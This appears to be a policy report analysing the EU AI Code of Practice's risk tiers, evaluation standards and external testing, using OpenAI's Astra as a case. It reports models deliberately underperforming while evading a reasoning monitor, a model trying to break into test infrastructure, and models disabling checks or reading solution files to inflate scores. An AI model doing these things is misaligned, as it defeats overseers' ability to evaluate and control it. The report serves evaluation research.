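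In its public Framework, OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no more than public resources do, or gives material technical help to attacks that use known methods |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Without human help, finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them, or plans and carries out novel attacks from only a broad goal |

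These descriptions are concrete, but a tester would have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a target well defended. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a cyber tier that is easier to measure. A model reaches this tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two testers using the same challenges should get similar answers, though solving a challenge is not the same as attacking a real company. METR also attaches safeguards to the tier, such as identity checks for users who want the model's advanced hacking abilities. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe any of these definitions.

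OpenAI measures its tiers indirectly, mainly with test scores that it chooses in advance as signs that a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company also consults experts and makes what it calls a holistic judgment. OpenAI's system card for Astra, for example, reports the model's results on biology tests. On one set of virology questions, OpenAI set the mark at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra got 56 percent. Astra passed the marks on three of four such tests after OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical risk without claiming to have proved that it was.

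OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its Critical threshold for cyber offence, which OpenAI defines in nearly the same words as Tier 3. This is a problem under the Code because Tier 3 is the highest cyber tier in the Framework OpenAI published in May, which leaves no tier that the model has not reached. METR's template covers a similar case for biological risk, where a company whose models have already reached the tier needs another one above it. OpenAI may have added a higher cyber tier in the version it gives the AI Office. Without one, it would have no stated point at which even stronger hacking abilities would call for more safeguards.

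OpenAI's public Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires them. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had already moved persuasion out of the company's main safety framework. The company calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the effect of a campaign to sway an election depends on who runs it and how many people it reaches, which a laboratory test cannot measure well. But the Code requires monitoring in addition to tiers, and it has no exception for specified risks that are hard to measure.

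### The safety margin

Signatories must leave a safety margin when they compare a model with their tiers, but the Code does not set its size. The margin has to allow for later improvements, incomplete elicitation, and safeguards that people may get around.

OpenAI's margin for Astra was a rule to act if it could not rule out Critical abilities. It announced that it could not rule them out in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. OpenAI began to tighten its safeguards before it had established that the model had these abilities, and reached a firm conclusion on 1 September. Such a rule favours caution when the evidence is mixed, but gives less protection when a test score is misleadingly low.

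The same system card shows that this is a practical concern. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught it on fewer than 11 percent of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with close to 100 percent for the previous model. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried this on its own, though there is no sign that it did. Hidden underperformance would hardly matter for cyber offence, where Astra reached the top tier anyway. It matters more for the levels that OpenAI decided Astra had not reached, which are Critical for biology and High for AI self-improvement.

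### Deciding whether to proceed

A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

A provider can still release a model that reaches a high tier, because it considers safeguards when deciding on release. OpenAI released Astra at the highest cyber level it had defined. Before the release, it delayed parts of the model's development, trained it to refuse more cyber requests and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

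To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks with a possible shortcut: breaking into the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so they measure the models' tendencies, not what would happen in ordinary use.

These steps follow the Code's sequence fairly closely, but outsiders cannot easily check the last one. At a refusal rate of 91.5 percent, the model itself still does not refuse about one attempt in twelve, and OpenAI relies on other layers, such as filters and account monitoring, to stop those. It has not published how much risk it thinks remains or how much would have been too much. Its detailed reasons belong in the Model Report it must submit to the AI Office.

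### Trigger points and full assessments

The full procedure is too slow to run every week, so the Code combines it with lighter tests during development and after release. These tests may be automated and do not have to meet the Code's quality standards for evaluations. Providers run them at trigger points, which they choose and justify in the Framework. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of training compute, a new stage of development, or a change that gives the model new tools or users. If a lighter test produces a worrying result, the provider investigates further or carries out a full assessment.

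METR's template calls for testing at every doubling of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It also calls for tests after each phase of later training and before the model gets new tools or goes to new teams. If algorithms didn't change, a provider that first tested a model at 10^24 operations and trained it to 3.6 × 10^25 would test it five more times on the way. OpenAI is much less specific, writing that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to think the risk has changed. Such a rule works only if the company notices the change, whereas testing at fixed intervals would catch changes that nobody expected.

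Signatories must complete a full assessment before they place a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, describe assessment as continuous from the start of the main training run, though how far the duties reach models that a company has not released is a separate question. After release, a provider must carry out a new full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The Code's examples include:

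- a material change in the model's abilities, tendencies or tools, or in the computing power it can use when it runs
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new findings that cast doubt on the tests, or much better test methods

If the provider itself changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before it releases the change. Providers can reuse any earlier work that is still valid.

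The most capable models also need a new assessment at least every six months. A provider can skip it if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for every risk. OpenAI's version is slightly looser. It promises to decide every six months whether to update its report, and sees no need to if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exemption omits the word "materially" and also covers changes in the model's tendencies and tools. A model that gained access to new hacking tools could therefore need a new assessment under the Code even if OpenAI considered its underlying capabilities unchanged.

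### Who decides what is acceptable

The Code requires signatories to keep risks acceptable but lets them define "acceptable". They choose the risk tiers, judge whether a model has reached one, and decide whether the safeguards are enough. They must describe and justify these choices to the AI Office.

CSET points out that tolerance for risk may differ among the people affected, and that commercial interests can easily get in the way of caution. The company gains the revenue from an early release, while hospitals and power companies would suffer much of the harm from a cyberattack. The Code gives those groups no vote and only calls for the provider to describe whether outside views affect its decisions.

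One argument for the Code's approach is that testing methods change too quickly for fixed rules. OpenAI, for example, has dropped its capture-the-flag cyber test because recent models score too well for it to distinguish between them. If the Code had set a pass mark on that test in July 2025, it would have been useless about a year later.

CSET also notes that providers have to define their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them to suit a model they are eager to release. OpenAI published its description of Tier 3 more than two months before it suspected that Astra might meet that description. But the protection is limited, because a provider can revise its Framework at any time as long as it records how and why. The AI Office would see the change and could question it.

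Review by the AI Office is probably the more important safeguard. Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. An official who reads several Frameworks side by side can ask why one company's tiers are weaker than another's. But if every company tolerates too much risk, comparing them doesn't help, and the Code sets no maximum level of risk that the official could cite. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints in the drafting, but called the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

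The case for flexibility is much stronger for test methods than for the acceptable level of risk. Benchmarks stop being useful within months, but the release of a new model does not change how high a risk of a mass-casualty attack the public would tolerate. A regulator could set the acceptable level of risk and still let companies choose the tests.

### How company frameworks compare with the Code

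Many AI companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed. The *International AI Safety Report* update counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. Researchers have compared these frameworks with the Code and with risk management in other industries.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among its peers would score 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall is avoidable, since at least one company already follows each practice. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. More seriously,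 they found that many commitments are too vague for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

The SaferAI scores measure general risk management, not compliance with the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* addresses the Code directly by collecting passages relevant to each safety and security measure from the safety frameworks, model documentation and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. It uses the third draft, which had 16 safety and security commitments where the final chapter has ten, and it does not judge whether any company complied. The passages show what companies already said they did, which helps in judging whether the Code's requirements are realistic, but they are not evidence that the companies did it.

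The Future of Life Institute has compared the Code's final measures with the documents of eight companies. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) covers risk tolerance, and the companion *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) covers the search for risks. Both list a framework for each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The five frameworks date from April to September 2025, so the comparison predates the framework OpenAI wrote for the Code. The comparison works best as a baseline for measuring whether the Code changes what companies do.

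## What counts as a sound evaluation

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter sets the quality standard for the evaluations in a full risk assessment. Signatories must test with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The appendix also covers elicitation, tests of safeguards, and the staff, access and time that testers need. Signatories usually also have to involve outside evaluators, and the same requirements apply to them. The appendix doesn't name approved tests or set pass marks, whereas China's rules fix pass rates.

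The Code's definitions are close to those in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation. The paper proposed the same three criteria and a fourth, portability, which means that different organisations can run the same test on their own equipment with little extra engineering. The Code doesn't include portability, so a test could meet all three of its criteria and still be awkward to run outside the provider's own systems.

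### Internal validity

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. If a model fails a hacking task because the test server crashed, for example, the result reveals nothing about its hacking ability. The Code's glossary gives examples of how signatories can show internal validity:

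- using enough test items, and measuring statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a difference that really exists)
- disclosing the settings of the test environment and controlling for other factors that could explain the result
- keeping test questions out of the training data, for instance with "canary strings", unique markers that help developers find and remove test files
- repeating the test under different conditions, such as with stronger prompts or weaker safeguards
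- reading the model's outputs and the record of its actions in detail
- hiding from human graders which answers they are marking, or reporting how often graders agree
- using techniques that make the model's reasoning visible or measure its ability to evade oversight

A provider can choose among these because suitable evidence depends on the risk and the method. For example, a benchmark needs protection against leaked questions, while an uplift study needs comparable groups of people.

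Small changes in method can have large effects. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which changing the wording of benchmark questions or the structure of the test substantially changed the results. Even with the same wording, scores varied across one set of ten runs on a science benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that answers can vary even when testers set the model's randomness to zero. One cause is how servers batch requests.

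Errors can also push a score in either direction. According to the International Network, models sometimes find the answers online or in a solution file left in the test environment, or disable a failing check, all of which inflate the score. Misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals lower it. These problems don't show up in an average score, so the guide advises testers to read the transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. Other AI models can help scan large numbers of transcripts, but testers should compare a sample of their verdicts with human judgements.

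### What a score can show

Suppose a model solves 20 out of 100 hacking tasks. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, so 20 percent is only an estimate of the model's true success rate. A common approximation for the 95 percent confidence interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed success rate and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.2 and n = 100, the square root is 0.04, so the margin is about 8 percentage points and the interval runs from roughly 12 to 28 percent. About 95 percent of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

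What this means for a risk tier depends on where the tier starts:

| Tier starts at a success rate of | What 20 successes in 100 tasks show |
|---|---|
| 10% | The whole interval is above the line, so the provider should treat the tier as reached |
| 25% | The score is below the line but the interval crosses it, so the provider can't rule the tier out |
| 50% | The whole interval is below the line, so the model falls short of the tier on these tasks |

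In the middle case, the provider would need about 250 tasks to bring the top of the interval down to 25 percent if the score stayed at 20 percent. Alternatively, it could treat the tier as reached. The Code's safety margin is a reason for caution, but the Code specifies no confidence level and contains no instruction to compare tiers with the top of the interval.

Now suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a harder task. The formula above would give an interval of zero to zero, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to find the highest true success rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of 50 failures in a row:

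(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.058

The true rate could therefore be almost 6 percent. This result rules out a tier that starts at 10 percent, but not one that starts at 5 percent. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent would take about 300 failures without a success.

Even a low success rate matters when attackers can try again. At a rate of 5.8 percent, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If one success could cause a disaster, 50 failed attempts in testing are weak evidence of safety. The same arithmetic applies to attempts to bypass a safeguard.

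The way testers count attempts also changes the score. A model that solves a task on 20 percent of attempts has about a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Counting the best of five, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench, makes sense if real attackers can retry and recognise a success. The average over single attempts is more informative if the model gets only one chance. Repeating ten tasks ten times each gives 100 attempts, but it doesn't show how the model would do on 100 different tasks.

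Uplift studies need especially large samples. If 20 percent of people succeed without the model and 30 percent succeed with it, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few laboratories could recruit that many trained biologists, so a small study that finds no significant uplift may have had too few participants to detect it.

These calculations account only for chance variation. If the tasks are unlike real attacks, or the model is performing below its full ability, more attempts will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

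### External validity

External validity is how well a test result predicts the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code requires results to be "suitably calibrated" to serve as a proxy for that behaviour. A provider can support this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world.

Meta's safety testing of Llama 3, which Paskov and colleagues discuss, is an example of weak external validity. Meta measured how readily the model complied with requests for harmful content. However, anyone could download the model and cheaply remove its safeguards through fine-tuning. The result may have been accurate for the model Meta tested, but it was a poor guide to how a version modified by a malicious user would behave.

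A test can also show less than its name suggests. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, uses the example of a model that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That result alone doesn't show that the model reasons like an expert mathematician, because such reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and other abilities that the problems don't test. Similarly, a high score on virology questions doesn't prove that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work.

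Comparisons with people need similar care. Some risk tiers, such as METR's draft cyber tier, refer to human performance. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers need to measure and report human performance more carefully, and provides a checklist for doing so. If the people treated as experts had little relevant experience or too little time, the model would look more capable than it is.

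External validity is the hardest of the three criteria to enforce. Nobody can check a test of bioweapons assistance against real attacks, so a provider has to argue that the results apply outside the test. The Code's examples of evidence are mostly about documentation, and a provider could thoroughly describe the differences between its test and the real world without reducing them. The AI Office would then have to judge whether the test still supported the provider's conclusion.

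### Reproducibility

An evaluation is reproducible if repeating it with the same data, code, methods and conditions gives consistent results. Under the Code, providers can show this through peer review, successful repetition by independent third parties, or the use of public programming interfaces, technical standards and tools. They can also securely give the AI Office enough of the test data, code and documentation for someone else to repeat the work. This option matters for dangerous subjects because publishing bioweapons questions could help attackers and would let the questions leak into training data.

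To repeat a test, evaluators need far more information than the final score. The International Network advises testers to keep full logs and record the exact versions of the model and test code, the prompts, the scoring method and the company that hosted the model. The same model can have materially different abilities depending on the host, which may limit how much text the model can read or store its parameters less precisely to save memory.

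Public documents often lack such details. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standardised reporting, examines three models as examples, one each from the Gemini, OLMo and Qwen families. It searched technical reports, model cards, blogs and code repositories, but some of the information needed for a full account of the tests was missing. As a result, outside researchers often can't check a published score. These omissions don't breach the Code, because signatories may give the information to the AI Office without publishing it.

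Reproducibility also doesn't make a test correct. A test with the wrong answer key will produce the same wrong score every time.

### Bringing out a model's full abilities

Providers must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. The Code mentions fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing power while the model runs, higher rate limits, tools, and scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it plan steps and use tools. The elicitation must at least match the skill of likely misusers and the conditions in which the provider expects people to use the model.

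The provider's own risk scenarios determine which misusers are relevant. If a scenario involves an amateur with a chat account, testers might need only careful prompts and publicly known ways around the safeguards. If it involves an organised criminal group, they would also need custom scaffolding and perhaps fine-tuning. A provider whose scenarios include only unskilled attackers therefore sets itself a lower standard for elicitation.

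Test conditions have to match the conditions of use, so a provider that plans to sell its model as a coding agent has to test it with equivalent tools and scaffolding. The requirement also covers uses the provider is only considering, as well as known uses of similar models, unless the provider can exclude similar uses of its own model. A company that releases a model in a simple chat window may therefore have to test it as an agent if customers already run comparable models that way.

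Elicitation can also distort a score. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of tasks, and then report the result on those same tasks, some of the improvement may not carry over to others. The International Network calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets:

- two to five tasks for early experiments
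- 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for adjusting prompts and settings
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which testers don't look at until they have finished adjusting

With 100 tasks, the final score might therefore be based on only 25. If the model solved five of them, the earlier formula would give an interval from about 4 to 36 percent. Good elicitation makes the score less precise because the tasks it uses can't count toward the final score. The guide treats its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a provider with thousands of tasks can use a smaller share for adjustments.

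Providers must also minimise the risk that a model deceives them during a test. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers may bring out an ability it was withholding. Testers can also compare scores across versions and settings, read the model's reasoning, or look for signs of hidden knowledge in its internal calculations. None of these methods can prove that a model showed its full ability.

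### Testing safeguards under attack

Evaluators must test a model's capabilities with weak safeguards or none, because a refusal can look like inability. To measure what users can get the model to do, they must turn the safeguards on and try to get around them. Signatories generally need both kinds of test, because they must compare the risk from the fully elicited model with the risk after they have added their safeguards.

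The Code requires more safeguard testing when the release decision depends more on the safeguards. If a model couldn't help with a biological weapon even without safeguards, a brief test of its refusals may be enough. If it could help and only its refusals and a filter prevent it, both need thorough testing. The tests must include adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) and fine-tuning attacks. Providers have to consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has bypassed or disabled them, and how likely they are to become less effective.

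The last of these requires a forecast, because a filter that stops every known jailbreak on the day of release might fail a month later, when someone publishes a new one. Providers of open-weight models also have to assume that people will run the model without the filter.

The statistics above are hard to apply to safeguard tests. The success rate across 50 attempts is meaningful if the attempts resemble those of future attackers, but skilled attackers look for the weakest point and share what works, rather than choosing methods at random. One expert who spends a week on a single promising attack may therefore reveal more than thousands of automated prompts.

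### Staff, access and time

Testing teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so a team that tests biological risks would need people who understand both biology and AI evaluation. The Code gives three alternative signs of a suitable qualification:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having developed an evaluation method for the risk that is published and peer-reviewed, or widely used
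- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These qualifications are indications, and a provider could justify others. That flexibility is sensible in cyber offence, where some of the best hackers have no degree.

Teams also need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model, which complies with nearly all requests. It can also include activations, logits and gradients. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and researchers can sometimes use them to detect what it is representing. Logits are the raw scores it gives each possible next word fragment, and they can show that it nearly gave a different answer. Gradients show how small changes to the input or parameters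 would alter the output, which helps testers construct strong attacks.

Giving testers access to a helpful-only model creates a security risk, because the model would be dangerous if stolen. The Code directs providers to consider this risk and protect the evaluations accordingly. Testers must also receive relevant information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), training data and past results.

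The Code gives at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as an example of appropriate evaluation time for most risks and methods, not as a fixed minimum. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results. Four weeks may be plenty for an established benchmark but tight for an uplift study, because researchers have to recruit and train participants and give them enough time to attempt the task.

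One reason for the safety margin is that attackers may have much more time than evaluators. The Code's separate rules on protecting models from theft describe a threat from roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If a provider expected a similar group to misuse its model, it would have difficulty matching that effort in 20 business days, even with a larger team and full access.

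Compute, staff and engineering support must be adequate too. Engineers have to be able to rerun tests and fix bugs or refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. The Code doesn't give a figure for any of these resources.

### "Best practice" and "state of the art"

The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Suppose every large laboratory tests for sandbagging by reading the model's written reasoning, while a few researchers have shown that fine-tuning detects it more reliably. Reading the reasoning would then be best practice, and fine-tuning would be the state of the art.

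Many requirements in Appendix 3, including those on elicitation and safeguard tests, call for at least the state of the art. The Code's recitals leave some room for simpler methods when these can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. They also encourage providers to use new methods that go beyond the state of the art, and say that equally safe and more efficient alternatives merit wider adoption. A provider must be able to justify its choice of method to the AI Office on request.

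The Code's moving standard requires providers to replace benchmarks that are no longer informative. It also stops a handful of companies from setting the requirement themselves. If the Code required only best practice, they could all keep using the same weak method and still comply.

But a moving standard is hard to enforce. To show that a provider fell short, the AI Office would have to establish which methods were at the forefront when the provider ran its tests, and that the provider could reasonably have used them. Researchers may disagree about whether a new technique works, and some techniques may be known only inside one laboratory. The volume of advice also makes enforcement harder. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of recommended evaluation practices, collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies. It also notes that practices for testing agents may have to keep changing.

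Enforcement will probably be easiest for clear failures. An official can see that a provider tested an agent without tools, or reported a score from ten tasks with no margin of error, even without knowing which elicitation method is best. Disputes between two respectable methods will be much harder to settle, and the Code doesn't assign any body to publish an authoritative list of methods.

Paskov and colleagues proposed a standing taskforce of independent researchers to maintain and update evaluation standards. They suggested attaching it to the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, or to the AI Act's advisory forum. They warned that rigid standards could hold back progress in evaluation and even do harm. A taskforce would make a changing standard easier to enforce, because providers and officials could refer to the same dated guidance. But its members would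 have to keep pace with the companies, and companies might do no more than the guidance recommends.

### Two efforts to improve evaluations

In 2025, RAND and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre each published work on how to improve evaluations. Neither publication binds providers.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices that may improve internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Some apply to uplift studies or benchmarks, and others to many kinds of test. The paper draws on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields, and organises its advice into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. This order is useful because later stages can't correct some early mistakes, such as recruiting too few people for an uplift study.

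The earlier RAND working paper gives examples of such practices. Testers can randomise the order of questions, balance the groups in an experiment, show that test data did not enter the training data, and involve subject experts in designing the tasks. These are standard precautions in other sciences. The paper suggests these practices but doesn't measure how much each one improves an AI evaluation.

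RAND later examined uplift studies more closely in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Interviews with 16 people who run such studies revealed methodological problems at every stage. The solutions documented in the paper include shared libraries of standard tasks, which would make studies easier to compare, and test infrastructure whose versions are recorded. The sample is small, but few people have run these studies.

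The Joint Research Centre published *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study by an outside expert. The study reviews the available safety benchmarks and considers whether they could help decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. It deals mainly with classification, but its findings also apply to the tests that follow classification. It is based on the third draft of the Code and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

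Vanschoren found that safety benchmarks were much less developed than benchmarks of general ability. Tests for cyber offence were fairly mature, and several efforts to test for chemical and biological risks were under way. Tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. One survey found 144 safety datasets, but many covered narrow subjects, and many contained questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Much traditional safety research focused on harmful or biased content, while the Code gives more weight to misuse and security.

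To limit costs, the study recommends testing in tiers. All general-purpose models would undergo relatively cheap tests of general ability, along with efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a threshold, raised concerns or were meant for high-risk uses would then undergo more demanding tests for specific risks. Vanschoren also wants expert groups to review benchmarks continuously, with updates about every six months. He considers human red-teaming indispensable because a fixed benchmark can miss unexpected behaviour.

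RAND's suggestions would help a provider run a given test properly, while Vanschoren's main concern is that good tests for some risks barely exist. A provider could follow all of RAND's suggestions and still lack a convincing test for loss of control.

### Limits of current methods

Findings from 2026 suggest that some common kinds of evaluation evidence are becoming less reliable as models improve. One problem is saturation, when the best models score so well on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. The International Network tells testers of the most advanced models to watch for this. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has an ability, but not how far that ability extends beyond the test, so it is of little use in ruling out a higher risk tier.

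Even regular benchmark updates may not keep up with model progress. Vanschoren cites METR's finding that the length of task a model completes half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time on its largely software-based tasks at about 3.6 months. Between six-monthly benchmark updates, task length would grow 1.8-fold at the older rate and more than triple at the newer one.

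Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. An artificial company name or an unusually neat task might reveal that the outcome won't affect anyone. The International Network describes this as a challenge to external validity, since real users don't supply such clues. It recommends that testers report whenever a model states that it may be in a test. But a model can recognise a test without stating this, and measuring unstated awareness remains an open research problem.

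The Code's glossary mentions reasoning traces as evidence of internal validity, provided that they are readable and represent the model's inner workings. These traces are becoming less dependable. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that had caught nearly all of the previous model's deliberate failures missed most of GPT-6 Astra's. A trace that shows no sign of deliberate failure is therefore weaker evidence of honest effort than it used to be, which strengthens the case for giving testers access to model internals.

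These problems affect low scores most. If a model builds a working exploit under controlled conditions, that is good evidence that it can, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, the cause may be a lack of ability, weak elicitation or deliberate underperformance. Providers usually rely on this weaker evidence to argue that a model hasn't reached a risk tier, which is where a mistake would be most dangerous.

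### Standards that could replace the Code

Harmonised standards could eventually give providers a presumption of conformity, which the Code does not give them, but the standards now being written in Europe cover a different part of the Act. CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, are writing them in a joint committee called JTC 21. According to the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), companies can use these standards to help meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

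The Commission must request a harmonised standard before it can cite it in the EU's Official Journal, according to *From policy to practice* (2026), a set of training slides from CEN and CENELEC. The current request was for high-risk systems, so a standard for evaluating general-purpose models would apparently need a new or broader request. Experts would then have to agree on a text, and the Commission would have to assess it before citing it.

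The work on high-risk systems shows how long this can take. The European Commission adopted its request for standards in May 2023, and the Joint Research Centre warned in 2024 that writing a standard from scratch can take significant time. By October 2025 the work was so late that CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026, including a small group to complete six of the most delayed drafts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), they adopted a quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission still has to review such standards before it can cite them.

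That standard took 38 months from the Commission's request to its adoption. At the same pace, a request in January 2027 would produce a standard for general-purpose models around March 2030, not counting any review by the Commission. The work could go faster because the Code already provides a starting text, or slower because the science is less settled. The Code therefore seems likely to remain the main guide to evaluation for several years, probably with revisions.

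The process of writing standards has also drawn criticism. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work. This openness would matter even more for systemic-risk models, because only a few companies have much experience of testing them, and those same companies would have to follow the standard.

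International standards may offer a quicker route. Under the Code's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on them where they cover its requirements, though this wouldn't give a provider a presumption of conformity. The International Network's guide, which builds on NIST AI 800-2, a US government document on evaluation practice, could support parts of Appendix 3. But the guide is guidance for testers rather than a formal standard. It covers existing automated tests and leaves out red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of a model's tendencies and problems specific to testing agents. It also doesn't cover interpreting the results, which a provider has to do when it compares a score with a risk tier.

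A European standard would also have to account for how quickly evaluation methods change. Rules on reporting uncertainty, keeping logs and separating test data from training data should last for years, so experts could reasonably write them into a standard now. Specific benchmarks and elicitation techniques might be out of date before the Official Journal cited the standard, so they would fit better in guidance that the AI Office could update more often.

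## Testing by independent outside evaluators

The standards in Appendix 3 apply no matter who runs the tests, but a provider that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and its staff may all overlook the same problems. The Code therefore requires signatories to involve independent external evaluators. Appendix 3.5 covers testing before release, and Measure 3.5 covers their access to the model once it is on the market.

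The *Position Statement* that interface published after the third draft of the Code described mandatory third-party assessment as arguably the most contentious measure in the drafting and noted mounting opposition from industry. It described an assessment as including both tests of the model and a review of the provider's risk management. The final Code firmly requires only the tests, and calls for outside assurance of risk management "as appropriate".

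The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, argued that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's own safety processes. Internal teams know their systems better, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) called outside assessment indispensable to any robust risk assessment. The Code is compatible with both views because signatories must arrange outside tests in addition to their own.

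### Before release

Under Appendix 3.5, adequately qualified outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk the signatory has identified, unless an exception applies. A signatory may need several teams, since an organisation that is good at testing a model's hacking skills may know little about biology.

To be adequately qualified, evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and experience of running model evaluations. They must also have appropriate information security and agree to protect any confidential commercial information they receive. The signatory must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources, under the same rules that apply to its own testers. The signatory may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without their express permission. A company that could read an evaluator's questions might train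 its model on them, which would make later results unreliable.

One exception is for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for the risk in question.

The other exception is for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It can then go ahead without outside tests, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must also justify its use of the exception to the AI Office.

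A 20-day call followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. A provider that wanted to release a model on 1 March 2027 would have to open its call by 4 January, or earlier if it expected to need time to negotiate contracts or fix problems. Lack of time is still a weak reason for not using outside evaluators, because providers can usually estimate before the main training run whether a model will pass the compute threshold and can look for evaluators during training.

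The exception for failed searches has a more serious weakness. The Code doesn't specify what a provider must offer when it seeks evaluators, so low pay or strict secrecy terms could deter every qualified applicant. Going without outside tests may also have only mild consequences for the provider, because the Code doesn't specify how much weight to give the missing tests. If a model seemed well below a risk tier, its provider could acknowledge the uncertainty and release it anyway.

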